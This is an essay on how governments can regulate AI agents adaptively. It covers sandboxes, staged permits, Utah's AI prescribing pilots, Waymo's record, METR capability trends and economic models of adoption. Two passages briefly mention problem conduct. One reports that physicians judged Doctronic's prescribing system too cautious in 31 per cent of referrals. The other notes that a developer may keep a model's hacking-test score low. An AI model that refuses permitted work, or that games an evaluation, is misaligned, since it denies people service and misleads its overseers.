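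According to the law firm DWT (2025), a federal executive order of December 2025 aimed to pre-empt or penalise state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. DWT expected states to challenge any concrete steps taken under the order. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so developers have to keep complying with these laws unless Congress or a court intervenes.

China introduced binding rules for generative AI in August 2023. Under its Interim Measures, providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures do not apply to companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. They could cover a consumer agent, but would not cover an invoice agent that a company built for its own accounts department.

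### How precautionary are these regimes in operation?

The EU already places the burden of proof on developers of advanced models, and will place it on providers of recruitment agents from December 2027. But in most cases no authority can refuse permission before release, because providers assess themselves and authorities intervene afterwards. Providers may still assess their products honestly if they expect a thorough inspection, so much of the AI Act's precautionary effect depends on how often the AI Office checks the evidence and whether it is willing to order a recall.

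The American government took the most drastic precautionary step of the year when it removed two Anthropic models from the market because of harm that might follow, although it claims no general power to refuse permission for a model's release. It restored the models only after Anthropic made commitments. The government had set no public standard of evidence that Anthropic could have met beforehand, so other developers can learn from the episode that they should consult officials, but not how safe a model has to be.

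Both regimes regulate what a model can do much more strictly than what a company lets an agent do with it. The American scheme selects models for their skill at cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that was unreliable at handling money but poor at hacking. In Europe, the developer of the model behind an invoice agent must assess the risk of biological weapons, but a company can connect that agent to its bank account without an assessment or anyone's permission.

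## How are rules revised as evidence comes in, and is that fast enough?

A legislature that wanted to limit what companies let agents do would have to choose the first limits largely by guesswork. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich give an example of a bad guess in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. When steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the assumption that a government gets only one attempt at regulation. They do not conclude that governments should wait until they understand AI, because doing nothing also shapes how a technology develops.

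They want regulators to gather evidence throughout a rule's life, adjust the rule accordingly, and improve how they learn. They say this is rare because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and institutions favour stability, so rules often stay in place despite evidence that they need to change. An adaptive law therefore needs a provision that forces lawmakers or regulators to review it.

### Provisions that reopen a rule

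The table applies five such provisions to a company's invoice agent.

| Provision | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulatory sandbox** | Twenty companies let agents pay suppliers for a year while a regulator waives a rule that requires human approval. | Legal power to waive the rule, and enough cases to learn from |
| **Staged permission** | The agent's payment limit rises from $1,000 to $10,000 after a set number of correct payments. | A measure of success chosen beforehand, and a regulator willing to hold a company back |
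| **Scheduled review** | A regulator reconsiders the limit every January. | Error reports from deployers, and staff to read them |
| **Expiry date** | The limit lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it. | A legislature that can act in time |
| **Trigger** | The limit falls to $1,000 automatically if more than 20 payments in every 100,000 go wrong. | A reliable count that companies cannot easily manipulate |

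If a divided legislature fails to renew an expiring restriction, the industry is freed from it, whereas if it fails to renew an expiring permission, the company has to stop offering the product and so has a reason to come back with evidence. Such inaction is a real prospect in the United States, where Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock's essay on AI governance, *Radical Optionality* (2026). A scheduled review is less abrupt because the old rule stays in force while the regulator studies it, but that may also leave nobody feeling obliged to act on the findings.

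Reviews can also leave the most important part of a law unchanged. The EU's AI Act has well-regarded procedures for updating its details, but legislators fixed some basic definitions in the statute. One of them attaches systemic-risk duties to a model rather than to the company that makes it. The AI Office cannot change this, and Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear whether modifying an existing model creates a new one with its own full set of duties.

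Laws with built-in triggers can respond to new evidence without legislators reopening the debate. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online digest, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect only if AI develops in a particular way. Some would start when a measured threshold is crossed. Others would use sliding scales, such as taxes on the wealthy that rise automatically with inequality. He also borrows the decision tree from machine learning so that one law could cover opposite outcomes. It would introduce supplemental unemployment benefits if jobs disappeared, or improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if employment grew.

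Under Skladany's laws, legislators would not have to agree on a forecast, and companies would know in advance what each development would require of them. Several AI labs have already made voluntary pledges of this kind, to add a specific safeguard if a model gains a specific dangerous ability. Skladany considers these pledges insufficient because they do not cover every lab, carry no penalties, and let each company decide what is safe enough.

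The hard part is choosing the threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the bill's threshold would still have become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count, because it can change a number much faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 did this, and they think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups. But if an agency can move the threshold, companies have less of the certainty that Skladany wants to give them.

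Legislators must also decide whether to measure harm or ability. The share of payments that go wrong is close to what they care about, but it crosses the threshold only after companies have lost money. A model's score on a test of hacking skill could trigger a rule before anyone is harmed, but the score may poorly predict what the model does in use, and a developer may find ways to keep it low. Broad social measures such as unemployment can rise because of a recession, in which case a law that responded by restricting AI would not address the cause.

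### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is running a trial that combines a sandbox, staged permission and an expiry date. In October 2026 the state began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system selects a treatment from a preapproved list. It cannot prescribe oral drugs. These limits give it less freedom than most agents, but in the later stages it can issue a prescription before any doctor has looked at the case.

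In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the office and the state's licensing division relax certain state rules for Nolla for twelve months, and only for the service the company described in its proposal. Every other law still applies. Nolla may not suggest that Utah endorses its product, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

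According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, the trial has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
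3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians in 95 per cent of cases, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. Accounts of the trial differ in places. ABC News describes the final sample as 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

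Utah's power to run such trials has limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that the office can relax a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. A state also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the trial does not settle whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, or whether software may prescribe at all.

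An earlier trial showed that a sandbox also needs the trust of the affected profession. In that trial, which is still running, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the trial's immediate suspension. The board said it had learned of the trial only after it began. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still checking every renewal and that officials could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety targets. Officials have since set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped design the acne trial.

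### What 100 or 500 patients can show

Suppose the system makes no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases. How often might it still make them? If each prescription has the same independent chance *p* of being seriously wrong, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

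(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is 3 per cent for 100 patients and 0.6 per cent for 500. A perfect record over the first 500 patients is therefore compatible with a serious mistake in about one case in 170. If a mistake affected one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in 500 patients. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 3,000 patients without a failure.

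Even these figures hold only if reviewers notice every mistake, later patients resemble earlier ones, and the company does not change the system. The first two stages may last only twelve weeks, so they could miss harm that takes longer to appear. The final stage detects rare mistakes slowly. If the system treated 1,000 patients a month and physicians checked 10 per cent of them, a mistake that affected one patient in 1,000 would have roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in any month's sample. Reviewing all side effects helps, provided that patients report them.

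Meeting the 95 per cent agreement target leaves more doubt about a system than a clean record would. If physicians agreed with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 per cent. Not every disagreement is a mistake by the system, because doctors also disagree with one another. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommended renewals. When that physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic's system would therefore fail a 95 per cent target if only the first physician's opinion counted, but pass if the second opinion counted too. Counting a second opinion only when the first is unfavourable can only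 raise the score, so a regulator needs to choose the measure before seeing the results.

A system may also change after evidence about it is collected. Physicians thought Doctronic's system had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it referred to them, and one of the company's founders said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This may well be an improvement, but results from the cautious version would be weaker evidence about the new one.

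Whether 500 patients are enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. With acne creams, a mistake usually causes skin irritation, which the patient can end by stopping the treatment. Utah sets higher numbers for prescription renewals, which include drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors in those 1,250 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.24 per cent. The health policy scholar Michelle Mello considers the safeguards meaningful. Bressman (2026) is warier, and calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

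An invoice agent that makes 500 correct payments in a row could still plausibly have an error rate as high as 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a company making 10,000 payments a month could expect 60 wrong ones. Companies can collect more cases quickly, since 3,000 routine payments may take only days. But a record of small, correct payments is little evidence of how the agent would handle a rare, elaborate fraud involving a large sum, so large payments would still need a human signature.

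### Driverless cars in California

California has used staged permission on a much larger scale, for driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has completed all of these steps.

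Waymo's safety record is far longer than any a sandbox could produce. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Outsiders can check part of the analysis because companies must report crashes to the federal government, but they depend largely on Waymo for the number of miles and have to judge whether the human drivers are comparable. Even so, an 82 per cent difference is too large to be explained by modest errors in the comparison.

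After years of driving, Waymo's record gives strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans suffer a little over one traffic death for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three over the distance Waymo covered. With so few expected deaths, the actual count could easily be one or five by chance alone.

The total also doesn't show differences between kinds of road. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. An analysis of injury crashes would not have revealed this behaviour, because it caused no injuries. By the end of the month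 the company had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The ban still shows one advantage of staged permission. California withdrew only the part of the permission where problems had occurred. A week later the cars, which give more than half a million rides a week nationwide, were still running on city streets. The state did not need to write a new rule or decide whether driverless cars are safe in general. If permissions for office agents were divided in the same way, a regulator could, for example, suspend an agent's payments to new suppliers while letting it continue to pay existing ones.

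But California also had advantages that a regulator of AI agents would lack. Waymo needs a permit to operate, and anyone on the road can see a car drive past a barrier. When an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, the error happens inside a company's own systems, where outsiders are unlikely to see it, and the agent usually has no permit that a regulator could restrict.

### Seven doublings in two years

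Permits can change in a day, but general rules take much longer to write, and AI models are improving quickly in the meantime. METR, which evaluates frontier models, measures them by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were around one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

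It is not unusual for a major American regulation to take two years. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow roughly 100-fold in that time (24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings).

| Process | Duration | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's revision of its voluntary framework for agents | 4 months | about 2 times |
| One Utah trial | 12 months | about 10 times |
| A two-year rulemaking | 24 months | about 100 times |

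If a model had a 27-hour horizon when an agency proposed a rule, its successors would have a horizon of about 2,700 hours when the rule took effect, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person. The EU's 16-month postponement of its high-risk duties would alone give the horizon time to double more than four times.

The calculation assumes that the present rate will hold for two more years, and small changes in the rate would change the result considerably. Horizons grew from one hour to 27 in the 20 months to November 2026, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. That is one doubling every 4.2 months, which would give a factor of about 50 over two years. In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every seven months over the previous six years. At that rate, they would grow only elevenfold during a two-year rulemaking. Growth could also become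 faster, because AI is now helping to develop its successors.

METR's time horizon may not show how well agents would perform at work. Its tasks mostly involve software and have answers that someone can check, while office work depends on other people and on unwritten information. The 50 per cent success rate it uses is also far too low for tasks such as paying suppliers. For these reasons, and because companies are slow to hand over authority, a hundredfold increase in the time horizon would not mean a hundredfold increase in harm.

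How well a rule ages depends on what it regulates. A rule that a person must sign every payment above $10,000 works the same way whether the agent can work alone for an hour or for months. But a rule that a person must review the agent's work at the end of each task weakens as tasks get longer. After an hour the reviewer may have a few dozen actions to check, but after several hundred hours there may be tens of thousands, some of which can no longer be reversed. Rules that rely on a list of dangerous abilities or a fixed training cost are likely to age worst. A slow legislature would do better to write limits on actions into the statute and leave technical thresholds to an agency.

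### Missing evidence and unwelcome revisions

A faster process would not help a regulator who lacked evidence, and the companies hold most of it. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports include the number of patients it has served and "any outcomes they've observed". Those reports may miss a patient who gets a rash and stops using the app. Doctronic's first results also came from its own physicians, although Boyd's office has since begun an independent review.

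Regulators that rely on companies for evidence may not get all of it. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged her, which Cruise disputed. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The victim and the emergency services could contradict an incomplete account of that crash, but when an AI agent deletes customer records or misprices a loan, there may be no witness outside the company.

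In *Fostering the Common Good*, Voeneky and Schmidt (2022) propose that an independent commission of experts assess the risks of high-risk AI products and collect data on what the products do in real use. Companies would pay a financial guarantee into a fund before selling such a product, much as banks must hold capital against their risks. Voeneky and Schmidt argue that this would fill a gap left by permits, which companies can evade, and lawsuits, which companies can settle or escape through bankruptcy. The first payment would still depend on a risk estimate made before anyone had much experience of the product, so the scheme would need the commission's later data to correct that estimate.

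Planned revision also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser describe how political commentators attributed the European Commission's plan to revise the AI Act to pressure from the Trump administration, while the civil society groups that had campaigned for the Act defended it as it stood. Both sides' certainty troubled Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser. The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they had applied to anyone, so nobody could have learned from experience whether they were too strict or too lenient. The postponement may have been sensible because the technical standards were late, but it was not based on evidence from deployment. A law can make learning from deployment more likely by requiring whoever changes a rule to publish the evidence for the change.

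Tightening a rule also becomes harder as people come to depend on the product. Doctronic's founders say that many patients, particularly older people with several conditions, return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. An expiry date gives the state a legal way to end the trial, but those patients would then need appointments with doctors, who are already in short supply. Regulators could require companies to keep an alternative working at each stage, such as a doctor who can take over the renewals.

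### Preparing to regulate without restricting yet

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock accept that governments are slow, and argue that they should therefore start building the capacity to regulate AI before they need it. Hiring experts, setting up secure channels for sensitive information and drafting flexible powers all take years. Under their strategy, which they call radical optionality, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend heavily on preparing to regulate competently later. The argument rests on four assumptions: AI may transform society within ten years, nobody knows how, some government oversight will eventually be unavoidable, and the ability to provide it takes years to build.

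Companies would first publish what they can safely disclose and report more sensitive matters, such as safety test results, to a government office. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, but it was abandoned after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Independent auditors could later check whether companies follow their own safety plans.

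They would also protect employees who report serious dangers even if their company has broken no law. California's frontier AI law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing catastrophic risks, and a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would go further. Employees need this protection because much of what a developer might do is legal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as good at finding security flaws as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone.

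Their other proposals include better government testing, protection of models against theft, and higher pay for technical staff. They also think Congress should not override state AI laws until it has a federal rule to replace them, since doing so earlier would remove options and might be almost impossible to reverse. For rules that restrict companies, they favour flexible definitions and conditional rules that resemble Skladany's triggers.

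Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. A government might need to act within days if terrorists were about to use AI to make a biological weapon, which is why emergency powers were long a central subject of writing on AI governance. But a government can also use them to punish its opponents. Winter and Bullock cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic two months later supports their caution, but it also shows that a government may use an unsuitable power when it lacks a suitable one.

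Critics may object that a government with more capacity to regulate will regulate too much. Winter and Bullock reply that elected officials can supervise the agencies, and that most of their proposals only help the government to understand AI. This is convincing for reporting and whistleblowing, which restrict companies very little. Their argument that governments should spend almost without limit is weaker. They say that even a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost, but the same reasoning would justify nearly any measure with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that such AI may arrive soon, which they do not defend.

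A bigger problem is that an agency could read every report, conclude that a model was too dangerous to release, and still have to ask Congress for the power to stop it. At the rate METR measured, models could improve several times over while Congress debated. Congress could hold that debate beforehand by passing conditional rules with narrow triggers and prompt court review, without giving the president a general emergency power. These rules would have to be passed early to be of much use, so radical optionality needs more legislation than its emphasis on preparation suggests.

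Winter and Bullock's reports would come from the few companies that develop frontier models, so they would not show how often invoice agents pay the wrong account. Large deployers could show this in a short quarterly report that lists how many payments their agents made, how many the deployer had to reverse, and which model the agents used.

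## When is it better to wait, and when to learn by deploying?

Regulators can learn how often agents pay the wrong account only if some companies let agents make payments, which means accepting some wrong payments. Other dangers can be discovered without wider deployment, when researchers test an AI model or someone notices a problem over time. Economists call the first kind of discovery learning by doing and the second learning by waiting. Since 2023, they have built several formal models of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, with AI as the main example. These models give conflicting advice, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

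### If time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask when each sector of an economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a "disaster" arrives at a random date, after which the technology does harm wherever people use it. A disaster need not be a sudden catastrophe, and their examples include disinformation and mass unemployment. Sectors that can return to the old technology do so at once, but others are stuck. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harm learning.

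Every year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. In the model this is equally true whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so society can learn by waiting and loses only the extra output it could have had in the meantime. A sector should adopt the new technology if

αQN − QO > μλη [QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

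- QO and QN are the quality of the old and new technologies, which determines how much a sector produces with each. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector.
- gO and gN are the yearly rates at which the two technologies improve.
- δ is the yearly harm after a disaster for each unit of QN. Total harm is δQN, so a more capable technology does more damage.
- μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is.
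- η is the probability that the sector cannot go back.
- ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit next year than the same benefit today.

The left side is what the sector gains by using the new technology now. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The first term in the brackets is the present value of what the old technology would have produced. The second is the present value of the new technology's output minus its harm. When harm exceeds output (δ > α), the second term is negative, so subtracting it increases the loss.

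### When should an accounts department switch to agents?

Suppose the old technology is an accounts department run by clerks and the new one is the same department run by agents. The agents produce 20 per cent more, so QO = 1, QN = 1.2 and α = 1. There is a 20 per cent chance that the agents are dangerous (μ = 0.2). If they are, the danger takes ten years on average to appear (λ = 0.1) and then causes harm worth twice what the agents produce (δ = 2). The discount rate is 5 per cent and the old technology improves by 1 per cent a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real agents. The table shows the calculation for two rates of progress.

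| | Agents improve 3% a year | Agents improve 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from using agents now | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| Value of the clerks' work, lost if stuck | 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 | 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 |
| Harm minus output, if stuck | 1.2 ÷ 0.02 = 60 | 1.2 ÷ 0.01 = 120 |
| Expected loss | 0.2 × 0.1 × η × 85 = 1.7η | 0.2 × 0.1 × η × 145 = 2.9η |
| Adopt only if η is below | about 0.12 | about 0.07 |

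The department should switch only if the chance of being unable to withdraw the agents is below about 12 per cent with the slower rate of progress, or about 7 per cent with the faster rate.

Faster-improving technology calls for more caution because harm grows with capability. A department stuck with dangerous agents suffers more each year if the agents keep improving quickly. In the example, one extra percentage point of growth doubles the present value of that net harm from 60 to 120, while the gain from switching today stays at 0.2. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when the technology is improving fast, because most of its benefits lie in the future and a short delay barely reduces them.

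Waiting is useful in the model if no disaster occurs. After ten years without one, the probability that the agents are dangerous has fallen from 20 to about 8 per cent, and their advantage over the clerks has grown. The limit on η then rises to about 0.56 with the slower rate of progress and 0.39 with the faster one. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up. In Acemoglu and Lensman's own numerical example, the whole economy takes about 40 years to adopt a technology that improves by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years to adopt one that improves by 3.8 per cent.

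This result holds only if the harm is large. When the harm is smaller than the output the technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress favours faster adoption. An agent that occasionally pays an invoice twice belongs in this case. But they add that if the harm is uncertain, even a small chance that it is large makes a longer delay worthwhile.

Firms will adopt too early if they bear only part of the harm. In the example, a company that bears half of it would use δ = 1 instead of 2 and find switching profitable whenever η is below 0.4, more than three times the limit that is best for society. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order, because a use that harms the public may be profitable for the firm, as disinformation can be for a social media platform. A single tax on all AI use slows adoption but cannot correct that order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider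 keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it lacks the supervised trial that the term usually implies.

### If harm shows only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, about how society learns of harm. In its model, society discovers harm only by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely. Joshua Gans, an economist, calls the alternative "lab learning", which happens at the same rate however few people use the technology.

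The model has two periods. Suppose that using agents everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, but also a harm of 3 per period if they turn out to be harmful, which has a 40 per cent chance. If society could not learn whether they are harmful, it should refuse them, because the expected result is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in every period. But if it adopts them everywhere for one period, it finds out for certain. It then withdraws them if they are harmful, and gains another 1 in the second period if they are safe. With future benefits worth 90 per cent of present ones, the second period is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which more than covers the first-period loss of 0.2. Society should therefore adopt the agents even though it expects them to do more harm than good at first, because it can withdraw them if they prove harmful. In this example, adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below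 about 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if society could learn nothing.

The advice is less simple if society cannot withdraw the agents. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, as a share of full adoption, using the same benefit, harm and discounting.

| | 25% chance that agents are harmful | 35% chance that agents are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Society learns nothing | 100% | 0% |
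| Learns from use and can withdraw | 100% | 100% |
| Learns from use and cannot withdraw | about 78% | about 46% |

In the bottom row, an optimist holds back a little in case the evidence turns out badly. A mild pessimist, who would otherwise have refused, adopts partially to get the evidence. So irreversibility weakens the case for speed without fully restoring Acemoglu and Lensman's result. But if the chance of harm is high enough, a pessimist should not adopt at all.

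Gans also finds that preparing for harm can substitute for learning about it. If a bank can quickly recover misdirected payments, a bad agent does less harm, so there is less benefit in discovering it early. That weakens the case for deploying agents quickly just to learn from them, although it also makes deployment safer.

The model makes the choice starker than it needs to be because it assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in direct proportion to use. A trial on 1 per cent of users then has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Real trials usually provide much more information than that early on. Under the 3/*n* bound for a clean record, going from 100 to 200 cases without a serious mistake lowers the highest plausible error rate by 1.5 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 lowers it by less than 0.03. If the first cases are the most informative, society can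 often learn what it needs from a limited trial.

### Why taxes fail when people disagree about risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, include such a trial in their model. They also let the developer sincerely believe that the product is less dangerous than the regulator thinks it is.

Economists usually recommend taxing an activity that harms others, or making those responsible pay for the damage. Suppose a developer would earn 50 million dollars from a new agent. The regulator expects the agent to do 100 million dollars of harm to other people, but the developer expects only 10 million. Even if the law makes the developer pay for all the damage, the developer still expects a profit of 40 million and releases the agent. Liability would deter the developer only if it also expected the harm to exceed its earnings, and limited liability weakens the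 deterrent further.

A tax collected in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, can stop a release but is much less effective at producing a trial of the right size. Developers who are more confident that their agent is safe expect a larger market later, so they want a larger trial now. The correct tax therefore depends on each developer's private beliefs. If the regulator asks about those beliefs, developers have a reason to overstate their worry, because that lowers their tax. A uniform tax avoids this problem but leaves some trials too large and others too small.

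Guerreiro and colleagues show that a rule in two stages solves the problem:

1. The regulator either allows full release, if the expected harm is low enough, or requires a trial and caps the number of users.
2. After the trial, the regulator looks at the results and either approves the agent for everyone or orders its withdrawal.

The cap works because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. They all want a trial at least as large as the cap, so they all run one of exactly that size, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

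Their formula for the best trial size shows how much beliefs matter. Let the chance that a trial with *m* users yields useful information be (*m*/*k*)ᵃ, where *k* is the number of users that makes success certain and *a* is below 1, so that the first users teach the most. With *k* = 10,000 and *a* = ½, a trial with 100 users has a 10 per cent chance of success and one with 2,500 users has a 50 per cent chance. The best size is

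*m* = *k* × (*a*Λ*N*/*k*)^(1/(1 − *a*)), up to a maximum of *k*

where *N* is the whole population of users and Λ is the value of the information per eventual user divided by the net cost of exposing one more person now. For a population of one million and Λ = 0.01, the regulator would choose 2,500 users. A developer who is somewhat more optimistic and puts Λ at 0.015 would choose 5,625. These numbers too are only illustrations, but they show how a moderate disagreement about risk can more than double the size of a trial.

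Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026. Companies that use agents also have a reason to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying now, running a pilot and waiting when AI is improving quickly. A pilot costs less than full deployment, and the firm learns how to use the technology while remaining free to stop. But the firm is testing whether agents will pay off for it, and it may never look for harm to its suppliers or customers.

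A weakness of the two-stage rule is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge what is best for society by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the rule reliably enforces the regulator's mistake, at least until the trial produces evidence. The second stage also depends on being able to withdraw the agent. When a release can't be undone, the rule becomes a single decision to permit or forbid it, based on the regulator's prior beliefs.

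### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) has the most general of the four models, which allows both kinds of learning. At each date, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot later scale back down. It may learn more both as the scale grows and as time passes. The two can also interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years. The firm is more willing than society to take risks, because it gains disproportionately if the technology succeeds or suffers less if it fails. It may also know things that the regulator does not.

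Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have spread by each date. The firm may deploy as it likes up to the cap and pays nothing extra, but it may not exceed the cap. The regulator sets the cap according to how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given only what it knows, and updates the cap as evidence arrives. For invoice agents, the first cap might be 1,000 companies. The regulator could raise it to 10,000 the next year if the results were good, or leave it at 1,000 if they were bad. Amodei's "speed limit", by contrast, is a fixed waiting period.

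The first theorem concerns the policy's worst-case performance. A regulator often doesn't know how its firms learn or exactly what they want. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including any tax, guarantees society a better result across all these possibilities. Another policy might do better with a particular firm, but the regulator would have to know which firm it was dealing with.

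Intuitively, if a firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than its own plan, and the cap stops the firm from going faster. A firm with private information might go slower, which could deprive society of benefits. But because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, a reason strong enough to hold it back would also have persuaded a more cautious regulator. For example, if the firm stops at 200 companies when it could have had 1,000, it has probably seen something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Going slower than the cap allows therefore leaves society at least as well off on average.

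The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its word. A policy is "time-consistent" if the regulator could never clearly do better by switching to another policy for the time that remains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology can have only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best guarantee. A policy that paid firms a subsidy for expanding right up to the cap, for example, would not be time-consistent. Once it was running, the regulator would want to cancel the subsidy, because a firm that prefers to stop early usually has a reason that the regulator should welcome.

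This matters for the politics of revising rules because firms invest based on what they expect a regulator to do, and they can't rely much on a policy that the regulator will later want to abandon. But the theorem covers only a regulator whose goals stay the same. It doesn't rule out changes caused by lobbying or by a new government with different goals.

### Which assumptions fit agents?

| Model | How people discover harm | Can they withdraw the technology? | Advice |
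|---|---|---|---|
| **Acemoglu and Lensman** | Time passes, whatever the level of use | Not always | Adopt gradually, with the most harmful sectors last |
| **Gans** | Use, in proportion to its scale | Covers both cases | Adopt quickly if withdrawal is possible, otherwise often partway |
| **Guerreiro and colleagues** | A limited trial | Yes, in the main version | Run a capped trial, then approve or withdraw |
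| **Koh and Sanguanmoo** | Both use and time | No | Cap the scale and move the cap with the evidence |

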